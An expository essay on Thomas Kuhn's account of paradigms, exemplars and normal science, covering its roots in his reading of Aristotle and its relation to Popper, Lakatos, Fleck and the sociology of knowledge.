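# Kuhn's account of paradigms and scientific revolutions, and its use in the sociology of knowledge

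## The view of science Kuhn opposed and how he came to oppose it

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American physicist who turned to the history of science and then to its philosophy. His best-known book, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), presents a theory of how sciences change and has sold over a million copies (Wray 2021, *Kuhn's Intellectual Path*). Kuhn argued that a mature science alternates between long periods of research within a framework that hardly anyone in the field questions and upheavals in which another framework replaces it. The book brought the word "paradigm" into common use and started a long dispute among philosophers about whether scientists change their minds for good reasons. To Kuhn's discomfort, it also gave a starting point to sociologists who wanted to explain the content of science by social causes.

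In Kuhn's account, a field begins with a pre-paradigm period, in which rival schools dispute its fundamentals. One school then solves some problem so impressively that the others join it, and the field acquires a paradigm, which consists of the laws, models, values and model solutions that its members share. (Kuhn also used the word for the model solutions alone.) Normal science follows, which is research that solves puzzles within the paradigm without testing the paradigm itself. Some results, called anomalies, violate the expectations that the paradigm has created. If they resist explanation long enough, specialists may lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with them, and the field is in crisis. A scientific revolution occurs when another paradigm, incompatible with the first, replaces all or part of it, and a new period of normal science begins. Kuhn illustrated the pattern with optics,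 where a wave theory replaced Newton's particle theory of light in the nineteenth century, and the photon theory replaced the wave theory in the twentieth.

### The picture Kuhn had in view

On the cumulative view, investigators who follow the scientific method establish facts and laws, adding them to a stock that later generations enlarge and occasionally correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* summarises this older view as holding that theories come closer to the truth as the stock grows, and that the method guarantees this progress. A typical item is Galileo's law that a body falling from rest with acceleration a covers a distance s = ½at² in time t. Kuhn wrote that this leaves historians of science to find out who added each item and when, and to explain what errors and superstitions kept people from adding it sooner.

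Philosophers sharpened this picture by separating how scientists reach a theory from what justifies them in holding it. The separation was important to the logical empiricists, whose movement began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and treated the philosophy of science as the logical analysis of theories and their evidence. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach named the two sides the context of discovery and the context of justification, and illustrated them with a mathematician whose published proof differs from the route by which he found it. He assigned discovery to psychology and only justification to the logic of science, in a passage that *The Fall of Reichenbach* quotes in full. Richardson (2006) explains that the purpose was to distinguish the theory of knowledge from psychology. On this view, the philosopher asks only whether the evidence supports Galileo's law,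 not whether he got it from an experiment, an old book or a dream.

Karl Popper, an Austrian philosopher who accepted that separation but rejected much else in logical empiricism, thought that evidence never confirms a theory. His doctrine, falsificationism, holds that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, and that scientists should test their theories by trying to refute them. It rests on a logical asymmetry: no finite number of observations entails a universal law, but a single accepted counterexample contradicts one. Suppose that a theory T, together with a statement C of the test conditions, entails a prediction O. If O proves false, T and C cannot both be true, and if C is secure, T must be rejected. For example, given an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, Galileo's law entails that a body dropped in a vacuum falls 19.6 metres in two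 seconds. A fall of 19.6 metres would be consistent with the law but would not prove it, while a fall of 15 metres would refute it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Popper required an effect that others could reproduce, rather than one stray reading, but a single such effect was enough.

Popper held that science advances by removing errors, and he welcomed revolutions. Like the logical empiricists, he believed that a theory should be judged by its logical relation to the evidence, under rules that hold for every period. Kuhn came to doubt this, and he later disagreed with Popper about whether scientists ordinarily test their basic theories at all.

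### A physicist reads Aristotle

Born in Cincinnati, Kuhn took his first degree in physics at Harvard in 1943, worked on radar countermeasures during the war and finished a doctorate in 1949. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, he had begun to doubt well before then that he wanted a career as a physicist. James B. Conant, the chemist who was president of Harvard and had helped to lead the atomic bomb project, gave him a way out. Conant believed that a democracy needed lawyers, writers and senators who understood how research works, and that they could learn this without entering a laboratory, by studying episodes such as the discovery of oxygen in detail. In 1947 he asked Kuhn to help teach a course based on such episodes.

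Kuhn's assignment was the origins of seventeenth-century mechanics. To explain what Galileo had added, he needed to know what people had known before, so he spent much of that summer on Aristotle's *Physics*. As Wray recounts in the chapter *What Did Aristotle Teach Kuhn?*, he wanted to find out how much mechanics the Aristotelians had known and how much they had left for Galileo and Newton to discover. They seemed to have known almost none and left almost all of it. Aristotle's remarks about motion looked absurd and his arguments for them feeble. In a Berkeley lecture of 1976, *Does Knowledge 'Grow'?* (published in 2024), Kuhn explained that he did not dismiss Aristotle because Aristotle had done first-rate work on living things and a great many people had taken his physics seriously for a very long time. Then one day, as Kuhn looked up from the book and stared out of the window, he saw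 a new way to fit Aristotle's ideas together. Aristotle now seemed a very good physicist, though of a kind Kuhn had never imagined.

Kuhn's difficulty had been with words like "motion". Newton used the word for change of position, while Aristotle's term covers change of every kind, including the fall of a stone, the growth of an acorn into an oak and a sick man's recovery. This broader meaning rests on a different idea of what a body is. In Newtonian physics, bodies are made of particles of matter, and their qualities result from how those particles are arranged and move. In Aristotle's physics, as Kuhn read it, matter is a neutral stuff that is present everywhere and absorbs qualities like a sponge, and these qualities make it one body or another. Position is one of these qualities, so a body that moves changes a quality, much as an iron bar does when it grows hot.

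Changes of quality often run in only one direction, as when an acorn grows into an oak. If falling is also a change of quality, it too should lead to a natural end. For a stone that end is the centre of the universe, and for fire, which rises, it is the edge. The doctrine of natural places, though absurd as Newtonian mechanics, follows almost immediately.

Aristotle's denial that empty space could exist fits in the same way. If neutral matter is present wherever a body could be, space without matter is a contradiction in terms. He could have given up the premise, but that would have threatened other parts of his physics and astronomy. If space can exist without matter, it need not end where matter ends, so the universe might be infinite. An infinite universe has no centre, and without a centre, stones have no natural place to fall to and the stars have no central earth to turn round.

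In the 1976 lecture Kuhn called such interlocking parts the core of a theory, because changing one alone wrecks much of the rest. Outside the core lay questions that Aristotle had answered badly, such as what keeps a stone moving after it leaves the sling. His medieval successors improved on his answers, and there knowledge grew in the ordinary sense. The move to Newton, however, required a change of core. It is easy to list things that Newtonians could do and Aristotelians could not, but neither theory can be fully translated into the language of the other, so there is no common set of statements in which to record the gains and losses. This suggested to Kuhn that science undergoes revolutions, changes that could not be made up of additions and piecemeal corrections.

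Kuhn's experience of reading Aristotle is limited evidence about how scientists change theories. Wray points out that Kuhn published no sustained account of it until 1977, thirty years after the event, and Kuhn admitted that his sketch of Aristotle took liberties with the texts. A larger difficulty is his comparison of himself with the scientists. He said that he had done, in reverse, much of what Aristotelian physicists had to do to become Newtonians. But he was moving between two finished theories, and could do it in an afternoon. The natural philosophers of the sixteenth century did not yet have Newtonian physics, and the change took generations. The episode is good evidence that each theory forms a coherent whole, but very poor evidence that the change from one to the other was sudden. Kuhn himself wrote in 1962 that a revolution is never completed overnight.

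### Fifteen years to the book

Conant supported Kuhn's election to Harvard's Society of Fellows, which gave Kuhn three years from 1948 to retrain as a historian. Kuhn read Alexandre Koyré, who had studied Galileo in the context of the ideas of Galileo's time. He also read about the psychology of perception, Jean Piaget's experiments on children's notions of speed and cause, and a good deal of philosophy. In March 1951 he made a first attempt at his book in eight public lectures in Boston, titled *The Quest for Physical Theory*.

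Kuhn was arguing there against Karl Pearson, the British statistician, who in 1892 had described the scientist as a classifier of facts striving for "self-elimination" in his judgements. Kuhn answered that there are no pure facts that could produce a theory on their own, and that a scientist without any preconceptions would have to stop work. He blamed the error on textbooks. A textbook states s = ½at² and then describes an experiment that confirms it, and the reader supposes that the discoverer must have worked in the reverse order, from the experiment to the law.

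Kuhn used the story of Galileo dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa as his example of a history that people had made up in this way. The story's only seventeenth-century source is a disciple born thirty years after Galileo left Pisa. When a correspondent of Galileo's tried the experiment from the tower in 1641, the lead landed before the wood, because air resistance slows the lighter body more. In the same lecture, Kuhn rejected an early report by Galileo that lead falls faster than wood from a high tower, arguing that the laws of motion forbid it, but a paragraph later he explained why it happens. George Reisch, who edited the lectures, noticed the contradiction.

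Reisch also shows that Kuhn misjudged the logical empiricists. Kuhn thought they wanted to replace scientists' ordinary language with a formal one, and objected that research needs vague terms to develop. But Otto Neurath, a founder of the movement, had said in 1944 that empiricists cannot do without blurred expressions. *Structure* came out in the encyclopedia Neurath had founded, and Rudolf Carnap, one of its editors and the movement's leading logician, wrote to Kuhn to praise it. Kuhn took the letter for politeness and later regretted doing so. The common account that Kuhn overthrew logical empiricism is therefore somewhat exaggerated.

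Kuhn did, however, disagree with Reichenbach's followers about the distinction between discovery and justification. In *Structure* he granted that he seemed to be mixing the two, and said he had long taken the distinction to be about the nature of knowledge. But he found it very hard to apply to the situations in which scientists actually gain and accept knowledge. He concluded that the distinction was part of one theory of science, to be tested against the historical record like any other theory, and not a neutral rule that comes before inquiry into science. A follower of Reichenbach can reply that the distinction concerns what ought to count as a reason, so no record of what scientists did could refute it. Kuhn's argument does not fully answer this reply, but it leaves defenders of the distinction needing to show that rules of justification which fit no known episode are still rules for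 science.

The Boston lectures lacked a proper account of the time between revolutions. They already had a "crisis stage", but neither normal science nor the paradigm, and Wray's chapter *The Influence of James B. Conant* counts both of these among the elements that Kuhn did not owe to Conant. Conant did give him the method of case histories, and much of the idea that scientists think within conceptual schemes and give one up only when they have another. Kuhn arrived at normal science and the paradigm after Harvard refused him tenure and he moved to Berkeley in 1956. He spent 1958–59 at a research centre at Stanford, mostly among social scientists, and was struck by how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that physicists had firmer answers to such questions, yet physicists seldom argued about them. He traced the difference to achievements that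 a whole community accepts as models for its work, and called these paradigms.

### The sociology of knowledge before 1962

With that step Kuhn had made group agreement part of his explanation of science, which brought him close to a field he had not trained in, the sociology of knowledge, which is the study of how people's place in society shapes what they believe. Its founders took from Marx the idea that a class tends to see the world in a way that suits its position. Karl Mannheim, the Hungarian-born sociologist who did most to establish the field with *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), extended the idea to every party and school, including his own, but largely exempted mathematics and the natural sciences. He observed that "twice two is four" shows no trace of who first said it, or when and where, whereas a work of social science usually shows which school it comes from. The exemption makes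 sense if the cumulative picture of science is right, because method and nature then determine the result, and society can speed up or delay a discovery but cannot affect its content.

Robert Merton, the American who founded the sociology of science as a speciality, kept to much the same boundary. In 1938 he argued that Puritan values had encouraged the growth of science in seventeenth-century England, a claim about how many people took up science and what they chose to study. In 1942 he set out four norms of the scientific community. Scientists should judge claims without regard to who makes them, treat findings as common property, put the advance of knowledge before personal gain, and hold every claim open to criticism. Later he studied rewards, and argued that priority disputes are bitter because recognition for being first is a scientist's main reward. None of this was meant to explain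 why scientists believed one theory and not another. Some Marxists had gone further. In 1931 Boris Hessen, a Soviet physicist, traced the problems Newton addressed in the *Principia* to the needs of shipping, mining and war, but few Western sociologists followed him.

The predecessor closest to Kuhn was Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician whose 1935 book on the history of syphilis and its blood test had almost no readers at the time. Fleck held that a scientific fact takes shape within a "thought collective", a group of people who exchange ideas and come to share a style of thinking. That style directs what they notice and which questions they consider sensible, so on his account the content of a natural science depends on a community. Kuhn read Fleck during his fellowship and credited him with anticipating many of Kuhn's own ideas and with showing him that those ideas might need a sociology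 of the scientific community.

Kuhn was never comfortable with Fleck's idea of the collective, however, and complained in later years that Fleck wrote of it as if it were one large mind. Kuhn's own communities are small and specialised, and their members differ from one another. Wray compares them to biological species, in which variation among individuals affects how the whole responds to a new challenge. Kuhn said in his preface that he had left out almost everything about social, economic and intellectual conditions outside the sciences. He allowed that such conditions can matter, and mentioned the pressure for calendar reform that helped to turn an astronomical anomaly into a crisis in Copernicus's day, but he did not think that a full treatment would change his main theses. The Edinburgh sociologists who later built their "strong programme" on his book disagreed with him about this.

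## What a paradigm is

Before Kuhn, "paradigm" was mainly used in teaching grammar. A pupil who has learned *amo, amas, amat* can conjugate other Latin verbs by copying the pattern. Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, stresses that Kuhn wanted something less mechanical. Kuhn compared a scientific paradigm to a judge's decision in common law, which later judges must extend to cases that differ from it. In 1959 he used the word only for model solutions, but by 1962 he was using it much more broadly. Conant had warned him in 1961 that critics might dismiss him for using the word as a "magic verbal wand".

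Margaret Masterman, a Cambridge linguist and philosopher who admired Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, counted twenty-one senses of "paradigm" in it. In her paper in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), she sorted them into three groups: a whole view of the world, a set of habits that a community builds on a recognised achievement, and a device that scientists use to solve puzzles, which can be as simple as a piece of apparatus.

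Kuhn replied in a postscript to the second edition, published in 1970. He attributed most of the variation in his use of the term to careless writing. For example, he had called Newton's laws a paradigm in one place and part of a paradigm in another. Two meanings remained after he removed these inconsistencies. The "disciplinary matrix" is everything the members of a specialty share that explains why they communicate easily and mostly agree in their professional judgements. An "exemplar", one component of the matrix, is a concrete solved problem that they treat as a model for further work.

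Kuhn also admitted that his definition was circular, because he had defined a paradigm as what a scientific community shares and a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm. He proposed identifying the community first, from the conferences its members attend, the drafts they exchange and the papers they cite, and only then asking what they have in common. He expected such groups to have about a hundred members, and sometimes far fewer. A paradigm therefore belongs to a group of people rather than to a subject. There was no community of physicists before the middle of the nineteenth century, although people had studied heat and motion for much longer.

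### The four components

Kuhn listed four main components of a disciplinary matrix, without claiming that the list was complete. The first is symbolic generalisations, which are statements that members of the community use without argument and can easily put into mathematical or logical form, such as Newton's second law, f = ma. Some only describe nature. When physicists learned that the heat a current produces is proportional to the resistance and to the square of the current (H = RI²), they already knew how to measure all three quantities. Others also help to define their own terms. Ohm's law, I = V/R, could be right only if physicists changed what they meant by "current" and "resistance", and Kuhn thought this was why they had opposed it so strongly.

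Models give a group analogies and sometimes beliefs about what exists. A physicist may treat the molecules of a gas as tiny billiard balls because the comparison is useful, or may hold that heat really is the motion of a body's particles. Members of a group need not share every model. Chemists in the early nineteenth century agreed about the proportions in which elements combine but disagreed about whether atoms existed.

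Values are the qualities scientists want in their predictions and theories, such as accuracy and consistency. People who share a value may still apply it differently. Einstein found the inconsistency of early quantum theory intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected ordinary research to remove it.

The remaining component is the exemplar. Every physics student studies the ball on an inclined plane and the conical pendulum, and learns to use instruments such as the Wheatstone bridge, a circuit for measuring resistance. Their training later diverges. Specialists in solids and in field theory both use the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, but beyond the elementary cases they learn it from different solved problems.

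### How exemplars work

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an exemplar suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to solve them and sets the standard for a good solution. Wray's teaching guide *Thomas Kuhn The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* illustrates this with Johannes Kepler's account of Mars. Kepler proposed that the planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The obvious next question was whether other planets, moons and comets move in the same way. Kepler's account also gave astronomers a method, which was to look for an ellipse and adjust its size and shape, although each new body took some ingenuity.

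Newton's theory of gravity shows how an exemplar sets a standard. Many of Newton's contemporaries thought the theory defective because it gave no mechanism by which one body could attract another across empty space. Physicists later took it as their model, and by the time Charles Coulomb proposed a law for the force between electric charges, they no longer objected to a missing mechanism. Coulomb's law, F = kq₁q₂/r², has the same form as Newton's, F = Gm₁m₂/r², and this similarity counted in its favour.

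Kuhn thought that scientists also need exemplars to apply a law. He called f = ma a "law-sketch" because nobody solves a problem with the formula as it stands. For a falling body it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²). For a simple pendulum of length l it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), and for coupled springs or a gyroscope the resemblance to f = ma is harder to see. Students often report that they have understood a chapter perfectly but cannot do the exercises at the end. In Kuhn's view, they cannot yet see a new problem as like one they have already solved, and the exercises teach them to do so.

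Kuhn's best historical case is a chain of three problems in mechanics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its original height on a second slope of any steepness. He came to see a pendulum with a small bob as the same situation, since the bob also rises to the height from which it fell. In modern notation, and neglecting friction and the ball's spin, a body that descends a height h reaches a speed v given by v² = 2gh, and that speed can carry it back up a height of v²/2g, which equals h.

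Christiaan Huygens then asked how long a simple pendulum must be to keep time with a real one, such as a swinging rod. This problem is harder because the parts of the rod nearer the pivot would swing faster than the outer parts if they were free. Huygens imagined the rod as a row of Galileo's point bobs whose bonds he could release in mid-swing. Each bob would then rise as far as its own speed allowed, and their common centre of gravity would climb as far as it had fallen. If the parts have masses mᵢ at distances rᵢ from the pivot, and the centre of gravity of the total mass M lies at distance d, this condition gives the simple pendulum a length L = Σmᵢrᵢ²/(Md). For a uniform rod hung from one end, L is two-thirds of the rod's length.

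In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli used Huygens's device to find the speed v at which water leaves a tank through a small hole at depth h. While a small mass m of water escapes, the surface sinks slightly, and the centre of gravity falls as if m had moved from the surface down to the hole. If every particle then rose separately as far as its speed permitted, the escaping water would rise by v²/2g, and the nearly still water in the tank would hardly rise at all. Setting the ascent of the centre of gravity equal to its descent gives m(v²/2g) = mh, so v = √(2gh). Water leaves a hole 20 centimetres below the surface at about 2 metres per second.

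All three men relied on one principle, which eighteenth-century writers stated as "actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn remarked that the sentence is almost useless to someone who has not seen the problems, because it doesn't show what counts as a descent or an ascent when water runs out of a tank. This history is strong evidence about how mechanics developed, but weaker evidence that exemplars remain indispensable, since a student today can solve all three problems from the conservation of energy. The student still has to learn which energies to write down, though, mostly from worked examples.

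### Why examples come before rules

Kuhn argued more broadly that shared examples, rather than shared rules, hold a research tradition together. The rules he had in mind were explicit definitions, principles of method and general statements of what makes a problem or solution legitimate.

1. Members of a mature specialty mostly agree, without debate, about which problems are worth solving and which solutions are good.
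2. Historians who look for rules that would produce this agreement do not find enough of them. However they word a rule, some members of the group would have rejected it.
3. The members do share a stock of solved problems, which historians can find fairly easily in textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises.
4. People can apply a concept in the same way after learning it from examples, without a common definition.
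5. So shared examples can produce the agreement without a full set of rules, and probably do.

Kuhn took the fourth premise from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had asked what all games have in common. Wittgenstein found that games resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do, but that no feature belongs to every game and to nothing else. People still use the word "game" without difficulty.

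Scientists argue about rules mainly when they have lost confidence in their models or have not yet agreed on any, as they did when quantum mechanics displaced Newtonian physics. Reliance on examples also explains why neighbouring specialties can differ while accepting the same laws. An investigator once asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single helium atom is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, while the physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum.

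The second premise is the weakest, because a rule that nobody can state may still guide people, as the rules of grammar do. Kuhn's *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* gives a partial answer. He accepted that a philosopher could construct rules to fit everything a group has done so far, but pointed out that several different sets would fit equally well. Suppose physicists' measurements of voltage and current have always obeyed Ohm's law. One philosopher defines resistance as voltage divided by current, and another as the reading of a Wheatstone bridge. Then somebody tries much higher voltages, and the ratio begins to change. Ohm's law has failed by the bridge definition, but it cannot fail by the ratio definition, which implies instead that resistance varies with voltage. Past practice did not settle which definition the physicists held, so neither philosopher can claim to have found the group's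 real rule. (Sociologists later developed a similar idea into a general thesis about concepts, called finitism.) Kuhn conceded that this does not prove there are no hidden rules.

Kindi objects that the contrast between examples and rules is misleading. Any rule can be read in more than one way, and so can a second rule for reading the first, so people must at some point learn from cases how to go on. But once they have learned, there is a right and a wrong way to continue, and in that sense the example has set a rule. Kindi concludes that Kuhn was really arguing against abstract advice on method, such as "confirm your hypotheses". That seems right, and it does little damage to Kuhn's account, because scientists still learn the cases first and a written rule can't fully specify how to apply it.

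### Whether similarity is too vague

Everything resembles everything else in some respect. Saying that scientists see a new problem as similar to an old one therefore seems to explain very little unless we also say how the two are similar, and that looks like stating a rule. Also, A can be like B, and B like C, without A being much like C, so a long enough chain of similarities could connect a pendulum with almost anything.

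Kuhn replied with the story of Johnny, a small boy at the zoo with his father. Johnny can recognise birds but can't tell swans, geese and ducks apart. His father points out a swan, Johnny calls the next bird a swan, and his father tells him that it is a goose. After a few corrections Johnny names the birds as well as his father does, though he may be unable to define a swan. Kuhn suggested that the corrections had changed how Johnny perceives birds, so that some features, like the curve of the neck, now stand out and others fade. He was trying to model this process on a computer, which would place each stimulus in a many-dimensional space and adjust the distances until things with the same label lay close together.

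A definition would be a boundary around each cluster of birds. If Johnny draws the boundaries tightly, the next slightly unusual swan falls outside. If he draws them so widely that they meet, he loses the knowledge that there are no birds halfway between swans and geese. A compromise works for a while, but he may need to redraw it after each new swan.

So similarity can produce firm agreement if teachers correct their pupils in the same way and the things themselves fall into separate groups. Kuhn acknowledged both conditions, and said that a series of birds linking swans to geese would force Johnny to adopt a definition. This answers the charge of vagueness for cases close to the ones a community teaches, but one should expect competent people to disagree about cases far from them.

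Psychologists have since found that people apply many everyday concepts by judging likeness. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch showed that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others, so that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. She and Carolyn Mervis found that the most typical members are those that share the most features with other members, much as Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance would suggest. But these studies covered categories such as furniture, fruit and birds, and do not show that physicists judge research in the same way.

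Bird (2012), in *What Can Cognitive Science Tell Us About Scientific Revolutions?*, cites a 1981 experiment in which Michelene Chi and colleagues compared how experts and novices sort physics problems. Novices grouped problems about the same kind of object, whereas experts grouped problems that called for the same physical principle. Training had evidently changed which problems looked alike. But physicists can state principles such as the conservation of energy, so the result is about as consistent with learning rules as with absorbing examples. Bird also finds support in artificial neural networks, which learn from examples to recognise faces and speech. They show that such learning can succeed without written rules, but not that scientists rely on it.

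Trained perception can also go wrong. Bird compares the scientist to a connoisseur who recognises the painter of an unfamiliar picture. The art historian Max Friedländer trusted his first glance, and only about half of his attributions are still accepted. Bird concludes that good judgement of this kind takes long study and careful looking, and improves with reflection.

Hanne Andersen, Peter Barker and Xiang Chen tried to give Kuhn's concepts more structure by borrowing the "dynamic frame" from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. A frame represents a concept by a set of attributes, the values each can take, and the links between them. In a frame for birds, the attributes might include feet and beak, and webbed feet might go with a rounded beak. An animal with webbed feet but no rounded beak would then be an anomaly in a precise sense. A drawback for Kuhn is that a frame states the respects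 in which things are similar, which he thought one could usually leave unstated. Bird regards the approach as useful but too narrow to explain revolutions by itself, and expects more from studying the habits of thought that exemplars instil. The philosopher Thomas Nickles noted that Kuhn's own account has no place for instructive failures and contains little about how exemplars change, although the problems in a modern mechanics textbook are not the ones Newton solved.

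### Theories, thought styles and research programmes

Kuhn would have been content to say that scientists share a theory, but he thought philosophers used the word too narrowly, to mean a set of statements. A disciplinary matrix also contains values and practical skills. Masterman went further, in a passage reproduced on the blog Vridar (2022), and said that Kuhn never equated a paradigm, in its main senses, with a theory. Wray disagrees and counts "theory" among the three main meanings, as when Kuhn writes of the Copernican paradigm replacing the Ptolemaic one. Wray is right about the wording of the 1962 book, but Kuhn's later vocabulary makes the distinction between paradigm and theory worth keeping. For example, the two groups of physicists who share the Schrödinger equation have a theory in common but differ in their exemplars.

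Fleck's "thought style" is broader than either. Religious and political groups have thought styles too. Fleck described the styles as changing gradually, whereas a paradigm in a mature science grows from particular achievements that specialists can point to.

The closest rival to Kuhn's paradigm is the "research programme" of Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher in London who wanted to combine Kuhn's history with Popper's insistence on rational standards. Lakatos appraised whole programmes rather than isolated theories (Allan, *Imre Lakatos*). A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters have decided to keep, surrounded by auxiliary hypotheses that they may alter. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Lakatos called the ban on blaming the core the negative heuristic and the plan for improving the auxiliary hypotheses the positive heuristic.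 For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846.

Lakatos's hard core consists of statements, so it leaves out the skill of applying them, which Kuhn attributed to exemplars. Lakatos also expected several programmes to compete most of the time, whereas Kuhn expected one paradigm to dominate. Lakatos judged every programme by the same test. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which succeed, and degenerating if they only patch up failures. Kuhn nevertheless saw the resemblance, and in a 1990 letter that Kindi found in his papers, he wrote that he had often wished he had thought of "research programme" for the broad sense of "paradigm".

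### Are programming paradigms paradigms?

Programmers often use the word "paradigm" for a style of programming. Object-oriented programming, for example, organises a program around units that combine data with operations on them, while functional programming builds it from functions and avoids changing stored values. Robert Floyd, an American computer scientist, popularised this use in his 1978 Turing Award lecture and credited Kuhn. In *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?*, Kiasari (2025) argues that Floyd misused the idea. Kuhn expected a mature field to have one paradigm at a time, whereas programming styles exist side by side and programmers combine them. If these styles were paradigms in Kuhn's sense, Kiasari says, computing would still be in its pre-paradigm period.

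The argument works against the broad sense of the word but not the narrow one. Floyd began with a dictionary definition, "pattern, exemplar, example", and one of his cases was merge sort, which splits a list in two, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. Students who know it can apply the same plan to other problems, such as multiplying very large numbers. Merge sort is therefore an exemplar, like the pendulum, and exemplars have always existed side by side. Kiasari objects that this reduces a paradigm to a problem-solving technique, but Kuhn first used the word to mean a solved problem that others can imitate.

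Floyd reversed Kuhn's idea in one respect. He used "paradigm" for the general strategy of divide and conquer and treated merge sort as an instance of it. For Kuhn, the concrete solution comes first, and people may never state the strategy. Floyd also wanted teachers to name their paradigms and teach them explicitly.

Whole programming styles are harder to classify. Functional programmers have their own values and favourite examples, which makes their style look like a disciplinary matrix, but a programmer can use it in one part of a program and an object-oriented style in another. Kiasari reports that Greg Michaelson treats the styles as traditions within a single paradigm of computer science. That fits better than calling them rival paradigms, although a style may still have its own close-knit community. The same question arises about types of model in machine learning.

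## Normal science and fields said not to have reached it

Scientists who share a paradigm spend most of their working lives on what Kuhn called puzzles. A research problem is a puzzle, in his sense, when the community expects the paradigm to yield a solution, has familiar methods for finding one and shared standards for recognising it, and blames failure on the scientist rather than the paradigm. People doing a jigsaw likewise assume that the pieces fit together, know roughly how to proceed, blame themselves if they get stuck, and accept that arranging half the pieces into a pretty pattern would not solve it. A puzzle need not be important. Kuhn remarked that the most pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution.

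The moon's motion was a hard puzzle for eighteenth-century astronomers. The long axis of its orbit turns once in about nine years, but calculations from Newton's law of gravity gave about eighteen. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed adding a small term to the inverse-square law that would matter only at short distances. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Ducks, Rabbits, and Normal Science*, quotes Kuhn's comment that such proposals would have changed the paradigm and set a new puzzle without solving the old one. Clairaut soon found that his approximation had been too rough, and that a fuller calculation from the unaltered law gave about the observed figure.

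Normal science includes testing. In the paper that opens Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, Kuhn described a scientist who guesses that an unknown chemical contains a rare earth salt, or that an ingredient in laboratory rats' diet is making them fat. The scientist tests the guess and drops it if it fails. But the scientist takes current theory for granted during the test, so nobody treats the failure as evidence against the theory.

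### Three kinds of normal research

Kuhn divided normal research into determining significant facts, matching facts with theory, and articulating theory. Significant facts are those that the paradigm makes worth knowing precisely, such as the positions of stars, the boiling points of liquids and the wavelengths of light that each element gives off. Between 1870 and 1900, spectroscopists mapped these wavelengths ever more precisely. The historian L. Pearce Williams observed that they refuted very little but were certainly scientists.

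Matching facts with theory can be difficult because few of a theory's predictions are easy to compare with nature. Newton's second law, for example, was hard to test with a freely falling body, which moves too fast to time with an eighteenth-century clock. In the 1780s George Atwood described a machine that slowed the motion down. Two weights with masses m₁ and m₂ hang from a cord over a light pulley. The difference between the weights, (m₁ − m₂)g, moves the total mass m₁ + m₂, so the law predicts an acceleration a = g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂). With masses of 51 and 49 grams, the acceleration is g/50, and the heavier weight takes about 3.2 seconds to descend a metre, compared with less than half a second in free fall.

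Articulating a theory means filling in what it leaves open. Newton's law of gravity contains a constant, but for a century after the *Principia* nobody built an apparatus that could determine it. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the tiny attraction between lead balls, using a rod that hung from a wire and turned as the balls pulled on it. He reported the result as the density of the earth, from which the constant follows. Scientists also articulate a theory by looking for quantitative laws or deciding how to extend it to neighbouring phenomena. People who thought of heat as a fluid, for example, could explain what happens when hot and cold water mix, but had several ways to apply the idea to the heating of a gas under compression.

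### Why commitment might help discovery

Kuhn explained why he thought this work was useful in two papers he wrote before his book came out. He read *The Essential Tension* (1959) at a conference on identifying creative scientists, where many people assumed that a good scientist is above all a divergent thinker, who questions what everyone else believes. Kuhn pointed out that science students spend years on textbooks and standard exercises and rarely read rival accounts of their subject. Yet people with this convergent training have repeatedly overturned fundamental theories. In *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research* (1963), he argued that their dogmatism helps them overturn these theories.

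He reasoned that a theory gives exact expectations only after people have worked out its consequences in detail and built instruments to match. This takes years, and few would do it if they expected to discard the theory soon. Without exact expectations, nobody would notice a small misfit. For example, the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns by about 574 seconds of arc per century, and astronomers working within Newton's theory could attribute about 531 of these to the pull of the other planets. The remaining 43, roughly a hundredth of a degree, later counted in favour of Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers would not have found them if they had abandoned Newton's law in 1747 because of the problem with the moon's motion.

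This is a good argument that somebody must work a theory out in detail, but a weaker argument that this person must believe the theory, or that nearly everyone in the field must be doing the same work.

### Popper's objection and Kuhn's answer

Popper granted that normal science exists and thanked Kuhn for drawing his attention to it. But he felt sorry for the normal scientist, who had learned a technique without learning to ask why it worked. He recalled that in about 1933 the physicist Philipp Frank had complained about engineering students who wanted only facts they could apply and were uneasy about any theory still in dispute. Popper thought that if this attitude became normal among scientists, it would endanger science and even civilisation.

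Popper denied that normal science was the usual state of science. He said Kuhn's pattern fitted astronomy fairly well but not the theory of matter, where supporters of atoms and supporters of continuous matter had argued fruitfully since antiquity. He did allow that science needs some dogmatism, because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are.

Neither of them had counted how scientists spend their time. Masterman, who worked in computing, thought the existence of normal science was obvious to anyone who did research. Williams was more doubtful and cited Michael Faraday, whose published papers on electricity in the 1830s look like a perfect run of puzzle-solving, each step following from the one before. But Faraday's diary and letters show he had been testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force since 1821. If Faraday was typical,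 historians who rely on published papers will overestimate how much of science is normal.

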